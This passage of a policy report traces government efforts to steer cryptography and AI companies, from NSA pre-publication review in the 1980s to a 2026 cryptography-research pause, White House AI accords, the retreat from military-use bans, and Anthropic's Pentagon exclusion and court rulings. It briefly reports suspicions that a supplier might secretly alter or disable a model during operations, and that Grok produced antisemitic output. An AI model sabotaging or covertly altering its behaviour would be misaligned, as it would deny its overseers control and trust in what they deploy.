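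Under this system, an author would send the NSA a manuscript before publication. If the agency thought publication would harm national security, it could ask the author to change the manuscript or not publish it. An author who disagreed could take the dispute to an advisory committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody could force the author to accept the result.

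Some researchers sent their papers to the NSA, which objected to only a few. Many other researchers ignored the system. Authors commonly shared drafts with colleagues before the NSA saw them, and the field's main conference, which started in 1981, grew without requiring NSA review for acceptance.

Two later episodes show how little control the NSA had left. In January 1987 the Patent Office, this time at the Army's request, imposed a secrecy order on an identification method that three researchers in Israel had already presented in several countries. The method built on the zero-knowledge proof, which Shafi Goldwasser and two colleagues had introduced in 1985 as a way of proving that one knows a secret without revealing it. The government soon withdrew the order, reportedly after the NSA intervened. In 1989 the NSA persuaded Xerox not to publish a paper on encryption by Ralph Merkle, one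 of Hellman's former students. John Gilmore, who later helped found the Electronic Frontier Foundation, received a copy and posted it online.

Voluntary review never formally ended. It faded because authors lost nothing by ignoring it and the NSA would have had to persuade a growing number of people in many countries to take part. By the 1990s cryptographers expected each other to publish freely, although anyone exporting working software still had to follow the licensing rules.

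### The NSA's request of 2026

The NSA's next attempt involved far fewer people. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic was still publishing attacks that its models had helped find. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described one that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

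*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the government that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

*The New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), any further work was to go to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Three days later Reuters reported that Google had paused too. Reuters' sources dated Anthropic's pause to October and Google's to November, according to the version carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). VandeHei was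 less sure that every company had stopped.

On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices warned publicly that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. Their joint statement, quoted in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The offices did not name the affected systems. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reported that eight technology companies backed the government's call for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

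In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had reported them promptly and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. They did not mention a pause, and cited Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

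*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes caution about disclosure from slowing discovery itself. Goldwasser accepts that companies may need to hold back details while others repair their systems. But people trust an encryption method because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so less research would leave everyone less sure which methods are safe. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. She discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is a standard one among cryptographers.

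Her case is strongest against a long pause. A short one could still help if only a few companies can make these discoveries and the people who run vulnerable systems use the time to replace them. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates concern AI models in general and may not hold for code-breaking. If they are roughly right, though, the pause has used up much of the lead it was meant to protect.

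The NSA is considering rules that would outlast the pause. According to Reuters, they could require security clearances for sensitive work, limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses and give the agency a first look at significant findings. That first look would resemble the 1981 review system, except that the NSA might make it compulsory and would see findings even if no one planned to publish them. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. As of 7 December, the government had not announced any rules.

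Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that code-breaking was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results.

### How voluntary was the pause?

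Officials and reporters mostly describe a request, but Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the NSA "has already imposed" a shutdown. The difference matters because rivals can learn something about a company's judgement from how it responds to a request it can safely refuse. If the request is backed by a threat, they mostly learn about the government's power.

No one has reported a specific threat. But according to VandeHei, the NSA also examines unreleased models and occasionally slows them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and says the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. A company that expects the same agency to examine its next model has a good reason to cooperate, even if nobody mentions a penalty.

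The companies may also have agreed with the request. The NSA wanted them to do less of something they already considered dangerous, whereas the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow more uses of its model. The pause is therefore a poor test of whether the companies can resist a government.

A voluntary agreement could still become a norm of consulting the NSA before doing sensitive research. Persuading three companies is much easier than persuading a whole academic field, and each company will find it easier to hold back if it knows the others are doing the same. Secrecy makes this harder, because a company that cannot check whether its rivals have stopped has to rely on the NSA's word and risks falling behind if the NSA is wrong. A fourth company with a comparable model would weaken the arrangement further, especially if it were outside the United States.

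### The commitments of July 2023

Public promises avoid some of these problems, since outsiders can at least compare what companies said with what they did. On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have insiders and independent experts test new models for dangerous abilities, to protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to publish reports on their models' abilities and limits. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Most of the promises applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, and the promises were to last until regulation dealt with much the same issues.

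Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made part of the scheme mandatory by requiring developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The companies' promises remained, but the new administration showed little interest in them.

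Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Scores were especially low on protecting model weights, where 11 companies got zero. A company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would also have scored zero, so the scores do not prove that security was poor. They do show that outsiders could not tell whether companies were keeping one of their most important promises.

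Public safety reports came closer to being a norm. In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report, saying the release was experimental. OpenAI published no separate report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not at the frontier. Such excuses are evidence of a norm by Finnemore and Sikkink's test. That July xAI, which had not signed the 2023 White House commitments, released Grok 4 without a report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly, and xAI published a report the following month. By then companies expected reports even from a rival that had never promised them to the White House, although late and thin reports remained common.

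### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice-president presented it as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

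The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and agreed to a timetable. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reported that each company must set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of its models. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also lists January dates for control standards and board reviews. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the Accord.

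| | Commitments of July 2023 | Accord of September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX |
| Main promises | Test models, protect weights, publish reports, help people identify AI-generated content | Internal controls, internal and external audits, board oversight |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent experts take part in testing | Each company hires an external auditor |
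| Deadlines | None | 31 December 2026 for teams and auditors; January 2027 for control standards and board reviews |
| Penalties | None | None |

The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one important way, because an outside auditor could check promises that the public cannot, such as the protection of model weights. The value of that check depends on the auditor's access and independence, but each company will choose and presumably pay its own auditor. Companies must hire auditors by the end of December, but the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January, so at first the auditors will have no agreed standard to apply.

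Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but were not among the six signatories in 2026. Both supply AI to many businesses and government agencies, so their absence makes the Accord less useful as an industry standard, unless their customers start demanding the same audits.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the Accord binding. If the Accord stays voluntary, it will depend on officials continuing to care about it, as the 2023 commitments did. For now, the companies have a stronger incentive to keep their promises than the Accord's text suggests. Clayton leads the task force and also oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so a company that ignored the Accord would disappoint an official whose agencies may examine its next model. That incentive could disappear when Clayton leaves office. Outside audits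 are more likely to continue if investors, insurers or large customers rely on them by then.

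## How rival suppliers wore down early limits on military AI

The AI industry's first major dispute over military work was between Google's employees and its managers. Google had willingly agreed to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and in 2018 thousands of its staff demanded that it stop. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Less than seven years later it withdrew that promise, and by then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had loosened their limits on military use. Nobody has reported that a government order or threat led to any of these changes.

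### Project Maven and the protest of 2018

By 2017 American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. That April the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, set up Project Maven to apply machine learning to the footage. In his founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (2017), he first assigned the team to detect and classify objects in drone video for the campaign against Islamic State. The software would look for 38 classes of object and alert an analyst. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, hoped that each analyst could then do two or three times as much work. He thought the Pentagon could assemble such a system only with commercial partners.

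Google won a military AI contract in September 2017. It worked through another contractor and tried to keep its role quiet, but Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed it in March 2018. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 employees signed a letter in April saying that "Google should not be in the business of war", and that a dozen resigned. More than 700 academics signed a letter of their own.

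On 1 June Diane Greene, head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. The Intercept (2018) reported that executives had played down the contract as worth only $9 million while expecting the work to grow to $250 million a year. If that forecast was realistic, the protest cost Google far more than $9 million.

A week later, Google published its AI Principles. It promised not to design or deploy weapons, or any technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out technologies for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Google said it would keep working with the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

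The employees had asked for much more than this. Maven might have passed the new test, since software that labels objects in a video is not obviously a weapon and the words "principal purpose" are open to interpretation. The pledge covered what Google itself designed or deployed, so it was less clear how it applied to a customer who built a military product on Google's ordinary cloud services.

### Who took up the work

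Maven continued after Google left. Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project. The Maven team then kept using the algorithms, and another company maintained them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended the work, a rare case of a second large company turning Maven down.

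Other companies were more eager than Google. DatacenterDynamics reported that Microsoft began Maven-related work in 2019 for about $30 million, and Amazon in 2020 for about $20 million. Palantir, a data analytics company, built the platform that became the Maven Smart System, which combines the military's data sources and helps officers choose targets. Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Palantir took over Google's contract. Poulson questions that account in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, because public records do not show what work Amazon and Microsoft continued to do.

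The protest may have delayed Maven. One member of its team later claimed that without Google's resistance, better AI would have prevented the American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. That claim is hard to test, and the early software had other problems. The first special operators to receive it found it useless and disconnected it, and even after improvements, more than half of its detections were wrong.

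By 2022 a US Army unit was using Maven to pass target locations to Ukraine, 267 of them on its busiest day. Maven now has permanent funding in the defence budget. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) puts planned spending on the Maven Smart System at nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

Lee and colleagues, who are lawyers, infer that the Pentagon learned from Maven not to rely on voluntary suppliers, but they cite no Pentagon document for this. For seven years after the Maven protest, the Pentagon mostly bought from companies that were willing to sell.

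In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, said that the department had depended on one AI company, Anthropic, and would "never again" do so. Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026) reports that he described new deals with eight developers as a show of support from an industry that had recently avoided military work. Officials evidently still remembered the Maven period, but they responded by adding suppliers.

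### The retreat of 2024 and 2025

The military became interested in general-purpose models when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Several developers did not allow the military to use their models for fighting or spying. Four companies changed their rules within a 13-month period.

| Date | Company | Earlier limit | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | OpenAI | No "weapons development" or "military and warfare" | Dropped the military ban, kept a ban on developing or using weapons |
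| June 2024 | Anthropic | No weapons, surveillance or "battlefield management applications" | Allowed selected agencies to do foreign intelligence analysis |
| November 2024 | Meta | No military, warfare or espionage uses of its Llama models | Exempted American defence agencies and their contractors |
| February 2025 | Google | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | Dropped both pledges |

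OpenAI made its change without announcing it, in a rewrite it said would make the policy clearer. It told Army Technology that it was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the old ban had left it unclear whether such work was allowed. This ambiguity was a real problem, but an exception for cybersecurity would have solved it.

Critics quoted in The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) thought the new wording allowed much more military use. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, said that the wording put compliance with the law ahead of safety, and that much military activity is lawful. Lucy Suchman, who studies technology and war, said that OpenAI could now support military operations as long as its product was not a weapon in the narrow sense. The old ban may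 already have been weak, because OpenAI had declined a year earlier to say whether it would enforce the ban.

Anthropic kept its general rules but made exceptions for government customers. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) let the company tailor its restrictions to a customer's mission if it judged the safeguards adequate. The first exceptions covered "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis", such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. Anthropic said it was adapting its terms to governments' needs and legal powers, and that its bans on weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious hacking still applied.

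An exception weakens a policy less than deleting the rule would, because the rule still applies to everyone else. But outsiders cannot read the contracts, and the company can widen the exceptions without changing its published policy. Claude later became part of the Maven Smart System (GZERO Media, 2026), a use that seems to go beyond foreign intelligence analysis. By February 2026, Anthropic was defending two limits against the Pentagon, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

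Meta releases Llama's weights, so anyone can download the model and run it without Meta's involvement. In early November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an older version, despite Meta's ban on military use. Days later Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and to contractors including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, argued that wide use of American open models served the country's security and would help it compete with China. Meta could not practically enforce its ban against anyone who already had the weights, so the ban mainly restrained customers who cared about obeying it, such as the US government.

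Google gave the fullest explanation for changing its policy. Two of its executives wrote in *Responsible AI*, published on 4 February 2025, that AI had become a general-purpose technology as pervasive as mobile phones. They also cited global competition over AI and said that democracies should lead its development. The revised principles called for human oversight and due diligence but no longer ruled out weapons. Fortune (2025) noted that the post never mentioned the abandoned promises.

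EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) objected that the new language was vague enough to permit military weapons and surveillance, and a letter from Senator Markey's office also called the wording vague. Google's point about general-purpose technology does not answer this objection. The 2018 pledge already allowed Google to sell a general-purpose model to the military for most tasks, because injuring people is not such a model's principal purpose. Competition is a better explanation for dropping the pledge, because rivals could bid for weapons work that Google had ruled out.

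Google loosened its limits two weeks after President Trump took office, but the other three companies had loosened theirs under President Biden, so the change of government cannot fully explain the retreat. The companies may have copied each other, since each change made the next one less conspicuous. But they were also facing the same new customer and the same worry about China, so they could have reached similar decisions separately.

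On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies would develop AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, for national security work. The Pentagon did not specify the missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). xAI received its contract even though its chatbot, Grok, had recently produced antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". The 2026 dispute was over the terms of these contracts and later changes to them.

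### How much one refusal can achieve

Suppose the Pentagon wants a model for some controversial use and needs only one willing supplier. Four companies could provide it, and each refuses with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The probability that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so the Pentagon finds a supplier about 59 per cent of the time, even though each company is very likely to refuse. For all four to refuse 80 per cent of the time, each would have to refuse with a probability of about 0.95.

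| Situation | Calculation | Chance that the buyer goes without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only one supplier is good enough | 0.8 | 80% |
| Four suppliers decide separately | 0.8⁴ | 41% |
| Eight suppliers decide separately | 0.8⁸ | 17% |
| Four suppliers make one joint decision | 0.8 | 80% |

A company might give up because its own refusal prevents the use only if the other three also refuse, which happens with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51. Once any rival has signed, refusing no longer stops the use, although the company may still care about its own part in it. The first acceptance therefore makes others more likely. These later acceptances don't change the 41 per cent chance that all four refuse, because one willing supplier was already enough, but they give the buyer several suppliers and a stronger position in the next negotiation.

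If the four companies make a single decision together, the chance of a complete refusal returns to 80 per cent. If they act together half the time and separately the other half, it is about 60 per cent. But deciding together also raises the chance that all four accept from 0.16 per cent to 20 per cent. Coordination also fails if one capable company stays out, and a formal agreement among rivals to refuse a customer could breach competition law.

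A clear lead in quality has the same effect as removing the other suppliers. Anthropic had something close to such a lead in early 2026 because, as Amodei pointed out, it was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks. In March, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reported how defence leaders had realised that Anthropic was indispensable. Michael said that connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work, so he could not just switch on another. In October, Toh and Mullins still thought it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

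Such a lead gives the buyer a strong reason to find alternatives. According to Defense One, an Oracle executive told the news site Nextgov/FCW that the Pentagon wanted to replace Anthropic with four model providers, not one. If all eight companies that signed deals by May 2026 became good enough for the same work, and each still refused a particular use with probability 0.8, the chance that all eight would refuse would be only 17 per cent. The 0.8 is invented, and the true figure surely varies by company and by use, but the calculation shows how quickly the chance falls as suppliers are added.

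### Did Maven set a norm?

The Maven dispute did not set a durable norm against military AI. Microsoft and Amazon, the rivals best placed to follow Google's example, took up the work within two years. Some later developers did adopt broad military bans, possibly influenced by Maven. But they gave up little revenue by doing so while they had almost no military customers, and the companies began dropping the bans when such customers arrived.

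Google's pledge did better on the other tests for a while, surviving the change of president in 2021 and lasting more than six years. But Google could keep it and still do a great deal of military business. In 2022 the Pentagon gave Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion, work the pledge did not clearly forbid. This record is more consistent with commercial interest than with a norm that held even when it lost the company money.

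Google's staff protested again in 2026, when the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that close to 600 employees signed a protest letter, later rising to about a thousand. The later total was a quarter of the 2018 figure, although the company was roughly twice as large. Google replied that it "proudly" works with the military.

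Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, gave the reporter several reasons for the difference. Layoffs had weakened tech workers, and managers hoped AI might replace some of them. After 2018 Google had also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. The first protest therefore seems to have helped management resist the second, which is path dependence only in the broad sense that Pierson rejects. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had already accepted similar terms.

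Part of the 2018 pledge survived in weaker form. Google's 2026 agreement includes language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, though experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to follow it. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, Google's desire for this language suggests that some expectation remains about these two uses, even though Google did not insist on a binding limit.

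## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the two court rulings

Google settled for wording that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to follow. Anthropic held out for binding limits, and in March 2026 the Pentagon excluded it from military work through designations under two statutes. Anthropic challenged both. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California threw out one designation in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit appeals panel upheld the other by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. The two courts had much of the same evidence but disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted.

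### How the talks began

American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The July 2025 agreement, worth up to $200 million, was to run for two years. In August, Anthropic also agreed to supply civilian agencies, Congress and the courts.

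By January 2026, Anthropic's exceptions for military customers had expanded from foreign intelligence analysis to include offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But its terms for these customers had always banned two uses, which Anthropic called "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Lin found no documented supply chain concern about the company before late February 2026.

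The dispute grew out of a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic it had to remove every usage limit and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. From 4 December Amodei and Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, exchanged arguments and draft contract language by email. In January, during these talks, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all the department's AI contracts.

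Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred. He also seems to have offered some flexibility on the two bans. Michael later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but Michael described it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". An official responsible for military operations would understandably dislike having to call a supplier during one.

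### Anthropic's case

Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Language models sometimes behave in ways their developers did not intend, which is more dangerous when they work unsupervised. As the D.C. Circuit described it, Claude could in principle identify a military target, determine that the criteria for an attack are met and launch the weapon. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet do this reliably enough, given how serious a mistake would be. In an email of 15 January, he said the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models fail, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations.

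This is a strong argument for a temporary limit. A supplier usually knows its product's faults better than the customer does, and manufacturers often warn customers not to use equipment beyond its tested range. The argument for keeping the limit is weaker once the Pentagon has run its own tests or models improve.

Anthropic also doubted that Claude was reliable enough for mass surveillance, where it might collect more about Americans than the user intended. But its main concern was the law, which Amodei wrote did not anticipate how AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans." For example, American agencies have bought location records from data brokers without a warrant. Human analysts could study only a small part of such data, but a model could combine it into profiles of millions of people. A promise to follow the law offers little protection if Congress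 has not yet passed laws that address this ability.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon mainly argued that command belongs with the president and the defence secretary, because they answer to voters and Congress for military decisions and Anthropic's executives do not. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made the same argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but he argued that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the supplier of a mission-critical system reserves control over lawful military uses.

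Dependence on one supplier made that uncertainty worse, since the Pentagon could not replace Claude quickly. It would also need new versions of any model it used, so it would depend on the supplier's future decisions as well as on the product it had already received. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quoted Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, who said that AI in three months' time "will be totally different from the AI of today".

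This general worry became a specific suspicion after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. According to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeal ruling by the news site Bot Mutiny, media reports in the court record said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's part in the operation. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

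Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive who raised the question was worried about Claude's performance, the law or the morality of the operation. Nobody identified anything Anthropic had done to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to it. The executive's question is weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a mission, but better evidence that a supplier with usage limits may ask awkward questions at a bad time. That was reason enough for the Pentagon to want a different supplier.

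The Pentagon also denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic had banned. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the two bans would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and the dispute was mostly about who had the right to set them.

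### The two threats of 24 February

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. According to an undisputed account by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not say that it was not secure. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of whom would ever hold a veto over it.

Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

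The Pentagon threatened both to exclude Anthropic as a danger and to force it to keep supplying the military, which could not do without it. Lin took this as evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage. The Pentagon could answer that depending on an unreliable supplier for an indispensable product is dangerous, but that does not explain the second threat. If Hegseth had believed that Anthropic might secretly corrupt its models, forcing the company to keep supplying them would have been reckless.

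The Pentagon did not carry out the second threat, so no court has decided whether the Defense Production Act lets the government remove a usage limit. Similarly, no appeals court decided in 2016 whether the government could use the All Writs Act to make Apple write software.

### The refusal and the orders

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions" and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he argued that in a narrow set of cases AI could undermine democratic values or was not yet safe enough, and that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

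President Trump responded on social media at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". On its face, that would have stopped a military aircraft manufacturer from using Claude for its payroll.

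Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The Treasury and the State Department followed within days.

The Pentagon prepared its formal justification after Hegseth's announcement. Michael approved a four-page memo one working day later, on Monday 2 March. Hegseth made the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of them on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." A day or two later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

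### Why two courts heard the dispute

The Pentagon used two laws that let it exclude a supplier as a supply chain risk. Congress passed the first, now section 3252 of the military code, in 2010 because it feared that foreign spies or saboteurs could get into defence systems through global supply chains. The second, section 4713 of the public contracts code, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers agencies across the government. Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, describes section 4713 as rarely used.

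| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy |
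| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require advance notice | Advance notice, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Who reviews the decision | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Both laws require a written finding that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a supplier excluded under the 2018 law has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit. The law bars other courts from reviewing the decision. It does not cover actions under section 3252 or the announcements by Trump and Hegseth, so Anthropic could challenge those in a trial court. On 9 March the company therefore sued in California and petitioned the D.C. Circuit.

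On 26 March Lin suspended the section 3252 designation and both announcements, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk, the judges compared "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judicial management of how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". From then on, Anthropic was protected from the broader measures but remained excluded from Pentagon work.

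### Judge Lin's ruling

In August Lin made her ruling final. She found mainly that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. A company that claims retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government must then prove that it would have done the same without the speech.

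Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic, and most of the evidence came from the government's own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written that the company's risk level rose as it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The private negotiations, by contrast, had stayed polite.

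Government lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have assessed the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused silently. Lin gave two answers. First, the lawyers had also told her that the Pentagon feared hidden changes to the model regardless of its contractual rights. She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing. Second, the Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years without doubting the company's trustworthiness.

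Her second answer is stronger than her first. On 24 February, two days before Amodei's public statement, Hegseth told Anthropic that it could avoid designation by accepting the clause, which suggests that signing would have ended the matter. The dispute was already in the news by then, so the timing does not rule out retaliation, but it makes the refusal itself look like an important cause.

Lin's ruling on the contractor ban was simpler because the government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Its lawyers instead asked her to read his post as if he had meant something lawful. She declined because he had used plain words, had never withdrawn them, and could enforce them informally by giving contracts to other companies.

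She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. The law concerns an adversary who may secretly subvert a system, while Anthropic had openly asked for particular contract terms. By then the government had dropped its claim that the company could interfere with Claude during an operation. It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. That left only the Pentagon's distrust of the company, and Lin thought stubborn bargaining and public criticism could not make an American supplier a potential saboteur.

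The Pentagon had also skipped steps meant to prevent this kind of mistake. Hegseth did not discuss less intrusive measures in his letters to Congress, although the law requires him to. The department's rules call for the undersecretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating the contract.

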